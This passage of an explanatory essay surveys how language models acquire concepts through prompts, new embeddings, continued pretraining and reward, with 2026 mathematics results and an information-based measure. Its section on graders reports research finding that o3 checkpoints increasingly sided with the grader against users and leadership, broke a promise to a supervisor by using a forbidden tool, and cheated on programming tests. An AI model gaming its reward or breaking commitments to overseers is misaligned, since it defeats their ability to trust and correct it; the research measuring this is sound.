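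The models typically went wrong by assuming that energy was decaying and working back from that to the quantity in question. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so if its energy fell by 1 per cent a second, the amplitude after 100 seconds would be about 6 centimetres. A model that reasons like this will seem to have understood the new law until someone checks its numbers. Asking the model to check its own work is unreliable, because in each world the models missed the errors in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained any.

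The models could have built all of these laws from concepts they already had. The third law needs only "one per cent", "each second" and "everything". So the failures show that a model can use a familiar concept instead of one it could build, even when the observations contradict the familiar one. They don't show what would have happened if someone had told the models the law.

A second test, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), let models choose their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds. In each world, a model places particles, watches how they move, and submits both a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words. The best of eleven models passed in about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed in worlds with something hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't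 give the best explanations, so judging a model's concepts only by its predictions could mislead.

#### What a prompt can teach

A prompt can bring out a latent concept. It can also convey a constructible one, if someone can explain how to construct it and the model doesn't revert to an older concept. It can't supply an absent concept, because it doesn't change the weights. Talkie's Python programs were mostly small edits of the examples it saw, and they also stayed close to what the model could already do.

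A prompt can provide placeholder symbols, such as a set of new terms defined by one another, and a model may reason with them correctly immediately. But the model loses the terms when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies them again. A child learning to count keeps the list of number words for a year or more while she works out what they mean.

### A new word in a frozen model

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by an embedding, which is a list of numbers that the rest of the network takes as input. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a model new words by training only their embeddings. For each word, they did the following:

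1. They added the word to the model's vocabulary and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
2. They took 700 questions and added a request such as "Give me a ~foo answer", where "~foo" stands for the new word.
3. They paired each question with answers that showed the concept, such as flattering ones, and with the model's ordinary answers.
4. They used gradient descent to make the first kind of answer more likely than the second, changing nothing except the new embedding.

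If $e$ is the new embedding and $\theta$ stands for all the other weights, the training solves

$$\min_{e}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_\theta\!\left(e;\,x_i,\,y_i^{+},\,y_i^{-}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a question containing the new word, $y_i^{+}$ an answer that shows the concept, $y_i^{-}$ an ordinary answer, and $L$ a loss that falls as the model comes to prefer the first answer. Only $e$ changes, and it contains a few thousand numbers in a model of about four billion. The model can read the new word but can't write it, because the list of words it can produce stays the same.

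Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma-3-4B with seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers. On average, the new word closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers. The exception was long answers, at 36 per cent. The model surely knew what a long answer was, so a poor result with this method doesn't show that a concept is missing.

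Ten examples in the prompt closed only 46 per cent of the gap for the same model. That comparison favours the new word, which had 2,100 training examples. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, ten examples in the prompt closed 96 per cent of the gap.

#### The model's own descriptions

Nobody had given the model definitions of the new words, but it could often describe their meanings. It described the answers that went with the "wrong answer" word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To test such descriptions, the researchers asked the model twelve questions about each word, had another model condense the replies into an instruction, and put that instruction into prompts in place of the word. These instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves.

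If an ordinary English description works almost as well as the trained word, the model could already represent the concept and only had to be prompted for it. For most of these seven concepts, the new word was like "flurg" in the card-sorting experiment, a new name for a concept the learner already had.

Some of the descriptions would mislead a human reader. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as one synonym. When they then asked for "a lack answer", the model's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. A model that had learned a word for informed consent might likewise describe it in terms that make no sense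 to a doctor, or give a sensible definition that doesn't match how it uses the word.

#### What frozen weights imply

With the rest of the network frozen, the new embedding can only call on computations that the network can already perform. A single on-off unit shows what this allows and what it rules out. Suppose that it receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and also a number $e$ from a new word:

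$$y=[\,x_1+x_2+e>1.5\,]$$

The unit detects when both inputs are 1 if $e=0$, and when at least one input is 1 if $e=1$. So a new word can make a frozen network do something it never did. But no value of $e$ will make the unit detect when exactly one input is 1, because the new word only shifts the unit's threshold, and no threshold is enough for that task without hidden units.

A large language model can do far more than this unit, and nobody can list everything an embedding might make it do. Training can also give the new word an embedding unlike that of any existing word. Such an embedding may put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would, and activate a concept that the model represents but that existing words don't express.

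The study's best candidate for a new concept is "likely". An answer counts as likely if Gemini would give it a higher probability than it gives a reference answer. English has no ready word for this. Five examples in the prompt produced likely answers only 28 per cent of the time, while a new word, trained together with words for "short" and "numerical", produced them 67 per cent of the time.

However, the model may mostly have learned to associate the word with short answers, which are often likely ones. When the new word was used, 63 per cent of the answers were short. When the researchers asked for answers that were both numerical and likely, only 4 per cent were short, and the share of likely ones dropped to 24 per cent. That is still more than the 10 per cent they got by asking for numerical answers alone, so the word had some effect beyond brevity. But much of its success seems to have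 come from producing short answers, which it rarely did when combined with a request for numerical ones.

A new word can therefore let the model use a latent concept, perhaps even one that no prompt would bring out. It can do the same for a constructible concept if the frozen network can combine the parts, but not for an absent concept.

The method also largely skips the placeholder stage, because training ties the new word directly to a kind of answer. Teaching several words together introduces some relations between them, since a request may be for an answer that is both short and likely. But the model never has to learn a structure of words whose meanings are still missing.

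### Further training on text about the concept

To change what the network can compute, developers have to change its other weights, most directly by continuing pretraining on new text. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* They took 1,000 real concepts, half concrete, like "dog", and half abstract, like "love", looked up facts about them in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge, and replaced their names with invented ones. If the name for dogs were "blem", the training text would include sentences stating that a blem has four legs and can run. The researchers trained four models on such sentences, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on the same facts in different wording.

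The names were new to the models, but the concepts may not have been. A model trained on enough text about blems could infer that they are dogs, and would have learned only a new word. To check, a researcher could leave some facts out of the training text, such as that dogs bark, and test whether the model predicts that blems bark. Yao and colleagues tested facts that the models had trained on, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't cover broader abstraction or new combinations of concepts.

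#### Interference between related concepts

Concepts were harder to learn alongside similar ones. Yao and colleagues trained each concept together with 100 others that were closely, moderately or weakly related to it, then measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence:

| Model | Closely related | Moderately related | Weakly related |
|---|---|---|---|
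| GPT-2 Large | 57.5% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 75.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 80.7% | 82.8% | 88.1% |

The effect persisted even when the related concepts had no words in common. To look for a cause, the researchers identified the part of the network, called a circuit, that preserves most of the model's performance on sentences about each concept. The circuits of closely related concepts overlapped more, so the concepts may have been competing for the same connections. The gap was smaller in the three newer models than in GPT-2 Large, and it might shrink further in the much larger models that companies use now.

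This makes informed consent difficult to teach. The concepts closest to it include permission, assent and waiver, and a model has to learn how it differs from each. Teaching them all at once may blur the differences through interference, but if the lessons cover only informed consent, the model may never see the cases that distinguish it from permission. Mixing contrasting cases with plenty of unrelated text might be a reasonable compromise, but the study didn't test this.

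Earlier lessons can also help later ones. Models learned a concept's synonyms and opposites better if they had first learned its broader categories and subtypes than if they had first read invented biographies. Where the earlier lessons helped most, the circuit for the later material was least similar to the one that formed without them. The same lessons may therefore produce different internal representations in models that have learned different things before.

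#### Forgetting

Further training can also erase what a model has just learned. After teaching the invented concepts, Yao and colleagues trained the models on the biographies, and the concepts a model had learned most strongly tended to fade the most. In a separate experiment, they taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts and then trained it on the biographies. Afterwards, it could recall only 1.9 per cent of the facts.

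Repeating some of the old material during the later training prevented much of this loss. The model recalled 60.9 per cent of the old facts when the researchers repeated a randomly chosen tenth of the material, and 69.2 per cent when they used the shape of the circuits to choose the material most at risk. The experiment tested facts rather than concepts, and GPT-2 Large is a small, old model. Still, a developer who teaches a model the concept of informed consent early in post-training should test for it again at the end.

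#### Beyond the placeholder stage

Of the three methods, this one comes closest to bootstrapping. A model that has learned that a blem is an animal, has four legs and can run has linked an unfamiliar name to other concepts, so the name is a placeholder symbol. Training, unlike prompting, stores those links in the weights, where later lessons can build on them. But completing sentences about blems is closer to reciting the count list than to counting. The study didn't test whether a model could use its new concepts to classify new cases or draw conclusions that the text hadn't stated.

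Further training works for latent and constructible concepts, though a prompt often takes less work. It is also the only one of the three methods that could teach an absent concept, since continued pretraining uses the same procedure that gave the model its existing concepts. Teaching an absent concept may take a lot of text, though. The model that had never learned to correct its mistakes needed fine-tuning for about as long as its pretraining.

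To teach a model informed consent, the training text would need much more than statements about the term. A model pretrained only on text up to 1930 could learn to complete "informed consent requires" with "disclosure" and still approve of the Brooklyn cancer experiment. The text would also need cases in which patients signed without understanding, arguments for why their signatures didn't count as consent, and questions it leaves unanswered.

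## Teaching a concept by reward

All the methods described so far need someone who can state the concept or write text that expresses it. Reinforcement learning needs only a grader that can recognise a good response, which makes it attractive for concepts that people can recognise but struggle to define. But the model has to produce the responses itself, so the grader can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally.

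### The arithmetic of reward

As with Talkie's attempts at Python problems, a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts. With $p = 0.001$ and $k = 1{,}000$, this is about 63 per cent, so the grader will probably have a success to reward. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent for the same $k$. If $p = 0$, no number of attempts will produce a success to reinforce.

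The training rule shows why the model needs that first success. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a small group of $n$ responses to each prompt. Leaving out some refinements, the algorithm then moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for response $y_i$ and $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. Responses that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If every response fails, each reward equals the average and the sum is zero. With groups of eight and $p = 0.001$, that happens in more than 99 per cent of groups.

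Even a successful attempt gives the model little information. If the grader marks each attempt only as right or wrong, a thousand attempts with success probability $p = 0.001$ carry about 11 bits in total, enough to pick one item from a list of two or three thousand. A few sentences of explanation can convey far more.

Developers can first raise $p$, for example by fine-tuning the model on worked solutions or by giving it easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could do. The curriculum must contain easier problems that lead up to the hard one, and these are easier to find in arithmetic than in medical ethics.

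### Do models learn new skills from reward?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. They gave each model many attempts at every problem, used a program to check the answers, and counted a problem as solvable by that model if any attempt succeeded.

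The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

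Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model would have a 99 per cent chance of solving each, while the trained model could solve only the first.

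Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25 problems. On a harder competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions, called distillation, produced a model that did better than its base model however many attempts they were given. This fits Li and Liu's point that a stronger model's examples can introduce behaviour that the model being trained would otherwise almost never produce.

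The study is about combining concepts. Its problems need concepts such as remainders, loops and similar triangles, which are common in pretraining text, so it couldn't have shown a model acquiring a concept it lacked after pretraining. It does show that reinforcement learning did little to widen the range of problems the models could solve. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

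#### Reliable steps and long solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that reward creates new capabilities by making simple steps more reliable. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70 per cent, that probability becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$, about 70 times as high, although the model has learned no new kind of step.

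The experiment used four invented systems of algebra, each with an operation that combines two elements into a third. Models from three families practised only single operations and then had to carry out chains of two to five. How often a model completed a chain correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, the models could solve some chains that had been practically out of reach. They also became worse at some individual problems, because the training maximises the average reward and doesn't protect every skill.

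This dispute is partly about what counts as a capability. A model that solves a problem with a probability of about 0.0024 per attempt has a 27 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 1,024. With 1,024 attempts, Yue and colleagues would probably find that the model could already solve the problem. Wang and colleagues count it as incapable, because they set the limit at a success rate of about 0.023. Their definition is more useful to someone who needs an answer today, but Yue's is better for finding out what pretraining supplied.

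The five-step solution is not a new concept under either definition. The algebras were familiar structures, such as the whole numbers and the turns of a Rubik's cube, with unfamiliar names such as "knitting system". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reward may add no new knowledge. Their result is good evidence that reward helps a model with constructible concepts, since someone who can reliably apply "prime" and "digit sum" will combine them successfully more often.

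#### A few borrowed words

The third study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), examined where in a solution the improvement comes from. The researchers took a base model with 4 billion parameters and a version of it trained with GRPO. They had the base model write solutions to 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions.

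| Who wrote the solution | Correct on a single attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, using its own most probable token where the models disagreed | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model, using the trained model's token where they disagreed | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The effect of "Alright" is a clear case of elicitation, since the word contains no mathematics. The trained model uses it to begin long solutions in which it checks its own work, and the base model can apparently also write such solutions once it has started with that word. The later tokens mattered more, and simple rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce their effect.

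With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 per cent. The base model's variety was therefore still useful, as one would expect from the results of Yue and colleagues.

The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4 per cent borrowed from the trained model came to about 250 tokens per solution, enough to convey an idea. The trained model also had to read the whole solution so far to choose them. The 4 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much reward changes what a model knows. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the base model overlooks that two groups of solutions overlap, while the mixture checks for the overlap and gets the right count. The base model surely had the concept of an overlap but failed to use it at the right moment. The experiment suggests that most of the gain consists of better decisions about when to use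 familiar concepts, although it can't rule out that the trained model makes those decisions with the help of some new internal representation.

### Right answers without the concept

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ is about responses, and a model can give the right response without having the right concept. If a grader asks the model of 1930 whether each patient gave informed consent, and half of them did, the model will be right about half the time by guessing, so the grader can reward many correct answers even if the model lacks the concept. Gradient descent strengthens whatever internal activity contributed to those answers. In principle, many such steps could build a new representation, just as training led NETtalk's units to represent vowels and consonants, which they had not represented before. Reinforcement learning has also produced strong Go players from randomly initialized networks, and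 whatever those networks represent about the game, they learned in training.

So the arithmetic doesn't prove that reward can never create a concept. But a pretrained language model already has concepts that earn most of the reward. Suppose a mixture of permission and honesty gives the right verdict on 95 per cent of the patients. The model can collect most of the reward by relying on that mixture. Only the remaining 5 per cent of cases add reward for learning a new concept, and the model might learn those cases as exceptions instead.

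A developer can include more cases in which the older concepts fail, or can have the grader score the model's reasons as well as its verdicts. Reasons reveal more than verdicts about the concept the model is using, so grading them makes it harder to score well with the wrong concept. But a model without the concept will rarely give the right reasons, so $p$ becomes very small again and the grader has little, perhaps nothing, to reward. This is a strong argument for explaining the concept first and using reward afterwards.

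### The mathematics of 2026

The experiments above used small models. In 2026, much stronger ones solved famous problems in mathematics, and some of their methods surprised the experts.

The first historically significant proof by an AI model came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Combining ideas from two fields is impressive, but these ideas were already in the literature.

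OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better candidate for a new concept. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point must receive one of many colours, and each link specifies which colour at one end goes with which colour at the other. It implies that, given enough colours and the usual assumptions about what computers can do, no efficient algorithm can always find a colouring that satisfies just 1 per cent of the links, even when some colouring satisfies 99 per cent. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the proof led the MIT professor Dor Minzer and two colleagues to rush out a related result in September.

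OpenAI published its proof on 6 October, along with hundreds of other results. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, read it that day. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces her messages, in which she wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here spreads a piece of information over a long string of symbols, so that a few random checks can reveal whether the string is valid. A noise test compares the string at one position with the string at a slightly altered position. Moshkovitz found that the new code was neither of the standard ones for this purpose, the long code and the short code. She described it as recursive and compared it to the work of aliens.

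#### Is a new construction a new concept?

Mathematicians would call a new code a new object, and anyone who can use it in a proof has a concept of it. The code is still definable from older concepts, because the proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anything constructed in Lean must be defined using earlier definitions, which rest in turn on the language's basic terms. The concept was therefore constructible in the sense used here, and a learner could acquire it even if Fodor's 1975 argument is right.

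This applies to nearly everything in modern mathematics, so mathematical discoveries are a poor test of whether a model can acquire an absent concept. The whole numbers are also definable in logic, and Carey's reply about children applies here too, because a definition that exists afterwards doesn't show that the discoverer used it to reach the concept. To find out how the model reached the new code, researchers would have to study its internal activity while it worked, or at least its full reasoning. Summaries of its reasoning, like the ten mentioned in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, are not enough.

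Inventing a code seems to be a normal way for human mathematicians to make progress on these problems. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an account of the race in Chinese, reports that Minzer's team also used a new error-correcting code to prove its weaker result. Moshkovitz's surprise shows that the model's code was far from what experts had been trying, but it doesn't show that their concepts couldn't express it. Still, if the leap that Zahavy thinks language models can't make is just proposing an explanation or construction that nobody expected, they have now made it.

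A long proof can also consist entirely of familiar steps. By Wang and colleagues' arithmetic, a proof with 200 independent steps succeeds less than once in a billion attempts if each step is 90 per cent reliable, and about once in seven if each is 99 per cent reliable. Real proofs don't fit this calculation exactly, because a model can notice and repair its mistakes. But a model could go from never proving such theorems to proving them regularly by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows, without gaining a new concept.

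#### What is known about the model's training

OpenAI describes the model only as an internal frontier model and doesn't describe its training. It says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nobody outside the company can compare the model with its base version, as Yue and colleagues did with the models they studied, so we can't tell from the proofs what reward contributed.

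OpenAI's publications suggest that pretraining plays a large role. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that other methods mostly harness intelligence gained by training a predictor on a very large body of data. The post measures this with log-perplexity, a base model's average prediction error per token on text it hasn't seen. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

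Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The breakthroughs in mathematics therefore came when base models were improving unusually fast. Reinforcement learning may have made the long proofs reliable, however, so it would be a mistake to credit the breakthroughs to either pretraining or reinforcement learning alone.

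The training data are unknown too. Before OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking the company whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. The company replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. Mossel raises the same difficulty about secret training data.

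### Learning what the grader wants

In mathematics, a proof checker rewards almost exactly what the developers want. For most other goals, the grader only approximates what they want, and the model may already have a concept of the grader, or of what the grader will approve of, that predicts the reward better than the intended concept does.

Suppose a grader agrees with its developers on 99 per cent of responses. A model that does what the developers want earns the reward 99 per cent of the time, and one that does what the grader approves earns it every time. Training can't distinguish the two models on most examples, but it favours the second wherever the grader and the developers disagree.

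Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain choice and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If $f$ is the choice, the measure is

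$$\text{gap}=P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f)-P(f \mid \text{leadership wants } f)$$

where in each case the other party wants the opposite. A large positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows what it believes about the grader. Setting the two parties against each other was necessary because, in earlier trials, models that read about only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

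The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

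The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, which makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at learning from documents. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but did less well with a model trained to please users.

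The effect was smaller on two of the four main coding tests, and the evidence for it there was mixed, perhaps because the models recalled the documents less often. The documents about honesty may also have made promises more salient, since the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set than before. These limits cast more doubt on how widely the result applies than on whether it is real. Models trained to cheat on programming tests gave further support. For one of them, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

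None of this required a new concept. Even a model that has never been graded will have read about examiners, inspectors and critics, and about people who tell them what they want to hear. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has good reason to represent its grader, its users and its developers. Their method depends on this, because the documents can change a model's beliefs about the grader only if the model has a concept that fits the word. They didn't examine o3 before its reinforcement learning, so that training may also have sharpened the concept. They cite work on another model, Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training.

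The model of 1930 would have read about examiners too, so it would have a concept of satisfying one, but it may lack the concept of informed consent. If an examiner rewards its verdicts on informed consent, training could connect those verdicts to the concept it already has instead of building the new one. Adding more patients to the lessons wouldn't prevent this, because a model that correctly predicts the examiner's verdicts would earn full reward on the new patients as well. A developer could adapt the test by teaching one copy of the model that the examiner cares about, say, a signed form, and another copy that the examiner cares about the patient's understanding. If the model judges by informed consent, both copies should give the same verdicts.

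## Measuring whether training brought a concept out or put it in

Two models can start training with the same score and finish with the same score, even if one already had the concept and the other had to learn it. To tell them apart, researchers look at what happens during training, especially how much information from training a model uses to improve.

### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures this information in bits. If a model gives the correct label a probability of $p$, encoding the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 50 per cent and about 0.1 bits at 93 per cent.

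The researchers record the cost of each training label just before the model trains on it. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. The difference is the excess description length, or EDL:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, such as a description of a patient, and $y_i$ is its label, such as whether the patient's consent was valid. $\theta_{i-1}$ denotes the model's weights after the first $i-1$ examples, and $\theta^*$ denotes its weights when training ends, possibly after several more passes through the same examples. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss per label on new examples from the same source.

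The subtraction removes whatever the model never learned to predict. If the labels are random, encoding them takes as many bits at the end of training as at the start, so EDL stays near zero however long training lasts.

Suppose two models start at 1 bit per label and end at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. One stays at 1 bit for 20 examples and then drops straight to 0.1. Each of those 20 labels takes 0.9 bits more than a label does at the end, so the excess is 18 bits. The other model improves evenly throughout. Its labels take an average of 0.45 bits more than they would at the end, so the excess is about 450 bits. A developer who tested both models only before and after training would see no difference.

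The fast improvement suggests elicitation and the slow one suggests teaching. But the total from one training run can mislead. This table shows the EDL per example that each model would have if training had stopped earlier, or had continued with the cost staying at 0.1:

| Training examples | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 500 | 0.036 bits | 0.225 bits |
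| 1,000 | 0.018 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 bits | 0.045 bits |

After 100 examples, the fast model has absorbed 18 bits and the slow one 4.5, so comparing the totals would lead to the wrong conclusion. Donoway and colleagues therefore train on datasets of different sizes and look at how EDL per example changes. It falls steadily in elicitation as the dataset grows, but in teaching it rises at first, because each new example still teaches the model something that helps with the others.

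A model that already has the right concept may need only one example. Suppose it gives equal weight to eight rules for judging consent, and a particular patient's agreement is invalid under only one of them. The model then gives the label "invalid" a probability of one in eight, so encoding that label takes 3 bits. Those 3 bits are enough to rule out the other seven rules, and the model can judge later patients' consent correctly.

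For teaching, Donoway and colleagues analyse a task made up of $K$ separate things to learn, each of which takes one example. If knowing one of them saves $\Delta$ bits on every label that depends on it, then on average

$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n}\approx\Delta\left(\frac{1-e^{-r}}{r}-e^{-r}\right)$$

where $r=n/K$ is the average number of examples for each thing to learn. With 100 things to learn, EDL per example rises until the model has seen about 179 examples, then falls as more and more of the examples repeat what it knows.

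### Other causes of the same patterns

The formula for teaching also shows a weakness of the method, because the 100 things could be parts of one new concept or 100 unrelated facts or exceptions. A rising EDL per example is evidence that the model is absorbing new information, but that information may not be a concept.

Learning the answer format can also distort the trend. If every answer in the lessons begins with "The answer is", a model will quickly learn to predict those words. That can make EDL per example fall early, as in elicitation, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

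The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. In the example above, even the fast model's EDL per example is zero for its first 20 examples and then jumps. With much smaller steps, the same improvement might take several hundred examples and look as if training had taught the concept. Comparisons between models or concepts therefore need the same training procedure. The absolute number of bits depends on how they are counted. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) found that estimates of this kind were typically several times larger than those from another coding scheme.

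A concept that matters only in rare cases will hardly affect the average improvement. In the earlier example, permission and honesty together gave the right verdict for 95 per cent of patients. If learning informed consent saved 1 bit on each of the other 5 per cent, the average improvement would be only 0.05 bits per patient.

A developer working with the 1930 model could allow for some of this by training separate copies on 25, 50, 100 and more labelled cases and scoring only the verdicts. Repeating this with a concept the model certainly has, such as fraud, would show what elicitation looks like in that model. The method doesn't yet extend to training by reward, where researchers have instead compared how often models succeed over many attempts.

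### The companion experiments

Donoway and colleagues summarise a companion paper, *Bits That Count*, which tested these predictions on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected.

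The most convincing experiment changed what the models knew beforehand. The researchers chose a task that had shown the teaching pattern and taught the models a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with an operator. When they then trained the models on the task itself, it showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew it was there for the second round of training to bring out. This is good evidence that the trend depends on prior knowledge, not just on how hard a task is.

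Another result concerns LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning when EDL passed a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, or more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, the threshold would be about 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

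These thresholds are unlikely to be limits on storage. An adapter that can store a million bits about a new skill should also be able to store 100,000 bits about an old one. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter, far more than the elicitation threshold. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question, so the trend in EDL per example is a better guide for now.

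An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited the number of parameters that training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of text. Closing 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. These results, like the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found, suggest that the model already had most of what the tasks needed.

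#### Compressing what the model learned

Researchers can also measure the information after training. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed trained adapters to find the smallest file that kept 90 per cent of the improvement on new examples. Adapters trained on more varied material needed larger files. But the same datasets needed very different file sizes for different base models, and the ranking of datasets by file size could change from one model to another.

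The number of bits it takes to teach informed consent therefore depends on both the lessons and the model, which makes sense if models differ in what they already know.

The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor substitute for either measure. In one comparison, David and colleagues compressed the same adapter in two ways. The version whose weights were closer to the original kept 3 per cent of the improvement, while the other kept 86 per cent.

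### Facts that a model half knows

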